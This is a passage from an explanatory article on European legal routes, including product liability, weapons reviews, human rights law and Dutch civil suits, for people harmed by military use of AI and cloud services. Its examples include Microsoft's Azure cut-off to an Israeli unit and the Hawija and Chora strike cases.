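A new EU directive on product liability could help people injured in Europe. It treats software as a product and lets injured people sue its maker without proving carelessness. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive does not expressly exclude military products, though no court has yet decided how it applies to them. A developer could argue that the product became defective only when a defence ministry altered it, but that argument would not work if the developer itself had removed a safety filter.

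National courts may also hear campaigners who have suffered no injury. Three Dutch rights groups sued to stop exports of F-35 fighter parts to Israel, and an appeals court ordered a halt in February 2024. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that judges should not have assessed the risk themselves and gave the government six weeks to reconsider the licence, according to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license*. Exports stayed suspended in the meantime. If a group challenged a ministry's use of an AI system, a court might similarly order the ministry to reconsider without forbidding the use.

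### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The best-documented recent dispute between a supplier and a defence ministry outside the United States involved European servers. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), Smith said the review had found evidence of use that broke Microsoft's terms.

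Microsoft did not need a court to stop the prohibited use, because it ran the service and could turn it off. The case is a fair test of what a supplier can do, although the use was mainly storage, not an AI model working without its safeguards. No comparable breach by the US Defense Department is on record.

Microsoft learned of the alleged surveillance from a newspaper, although the data was in its own buildings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reported that the investigators used only Microsoft's business records and did not look at the military's data. The company said that customer privacy required this. OpenAI says its cloud service lets it verify how the Pentagon uses its models, but a cloud company that promises its customers privacy may be unable to check how they use its service.

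The cut-off may not have changed much for the military either. An Israeli security official told AP that it had not damaged operational capabilities, and Microsoft would not say how it would stop the work from moving to the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. By May 2026 some of Israel's defence cloud systems had moved to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*.

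Because the servers were in the Netherlands and Ireland, EU data protection law might offer a remedy. Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026) reported that Ireland's regulator had received a formal complaint. The regulator has no power over the Israeli army, but it could investigate and fine Microsoft for its part in handling the data.

### Article 36 and the Council of Europe convention

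Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Britain and every EU member state have joined the protocol. The United States has not, and reviews weapons under its own policy.

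Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only recommends targets. Such software does no damage itself, but an army that uses it to choose targets has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

The article does not cover changes to something a state has already reviewed. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review modified weapons too. The guide is not binding, and a new review for every software update would be unworkable. A sensible test is whether the lawyers who approved the system relied on the safeguard that is being changed. If they approved a targeting tool because it rejected old imagery, disabling that check calls for a new review. So does using the model to pick targets for the first time, but dropping a ban from a supplier's contract does not.

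A government could answer that its commanders must take precautions in every attack, whatever the software does. That answer is reasonable if an officer has time to check the date of an image, but much weaker if the system produces targets faster than anyone can check them.

Outsiders would learn little from even a thorough review, because the protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews or show them to suppliers, and no international body inspects them. Individuals cannot sue under the article, though in a national court a missing review might be useful evidence of carelessness.

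The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention requires governments to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but it excludes "matters relating to national defence". Governments may also exempt national security work if it respects international law. The older European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exclusion for defence. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Germany had a duty to investigate a 2009 air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and found that it had done so adequately.

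### What Dutch courts have given claimants

In the Netherlands, civilians have used the laws of war in an ordinary claim for damages. In 2007, Dutch forces bombed a walled compound during fighting at Chora, Afghanistan. The State argued that the compound was a lawful target because the Taliban had fired from it, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*. The District Court of The Hague ruled the attack unlawful in November 2022, and the government later agreed to pay damages and did not appeal. The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) described the case as unusual because the judges applied domestic tort law to alleged breaches of the laws of war.

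According to *Dutch bombing of quala during battle for Chora deemed unlawful*, published by the claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the court ruled against the Dutch State because it had not backed up its account of the target concretely enough. That approach would help the family of someone killed in a strike planned with the help of AI, because the ministry would have to explain why it believed the building was a target. A model's recommendation would be weak support for that belief if officials had disabled one of the model's checks.

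In June 2015 Dutch F-16s hit an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Eleven Iraqis sued the Dutch State, according to Dutch News' *Judges want more information in Hawija bombing case* (2024). The State argued that its forces could not have known that the bombing would hit civilians. In January 2024 the court ordered it to explain this argument further and hand over documents, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. In *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the peace organisation PAX took the order as a sign that the Netherlands can no longer deflect responsibility to its allies. If judges agree, a ministry that relied on an ally's AI model might have to find out which safeguards the ally had removed.

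A court can only obtain records that the ministry can find. The *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija* records a June 2026 debate in the Dutch Tweede Kamer about an independent inquiry into the Hawija strike. Video from the day after the strike had been missing for ten years. The ministry had told the inquiry that someone had recorded over it, then found it in its own archives after a newspaper asked. A second inquiry found no deliberate cover-up. An AI system's prompts and filter settings would be far easier to lose than a video.

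The liability case was still pending at the time of that debate, and none of the victims had received an individual payment. The defence minister apologised in Iraq in January 2026 for what he called an error based on inaccurate intelligence, according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*. The government has financed community projects worth almost €4.5 million and promised another €10 million. The minister's successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, still refused individual payments in June, as Metro's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reported. She said they would be hard to administer and could set a precedent. The ministry maintains that the strike was lawful.

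Yet in March Yeşilgöz had offered voluntary payments to the families of seven people killed by a Dutch strike in Mosul in 2016. The ministry had concluded that the targeted building was probably a home rather than an Islamic State headquarters, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Excuses Nederland voor luchtaanval Mosul 2016 waarbij 7 burgers omkwamen*. The ministry had not suspected civilian deaths until journalists investigated the strike in 2023.
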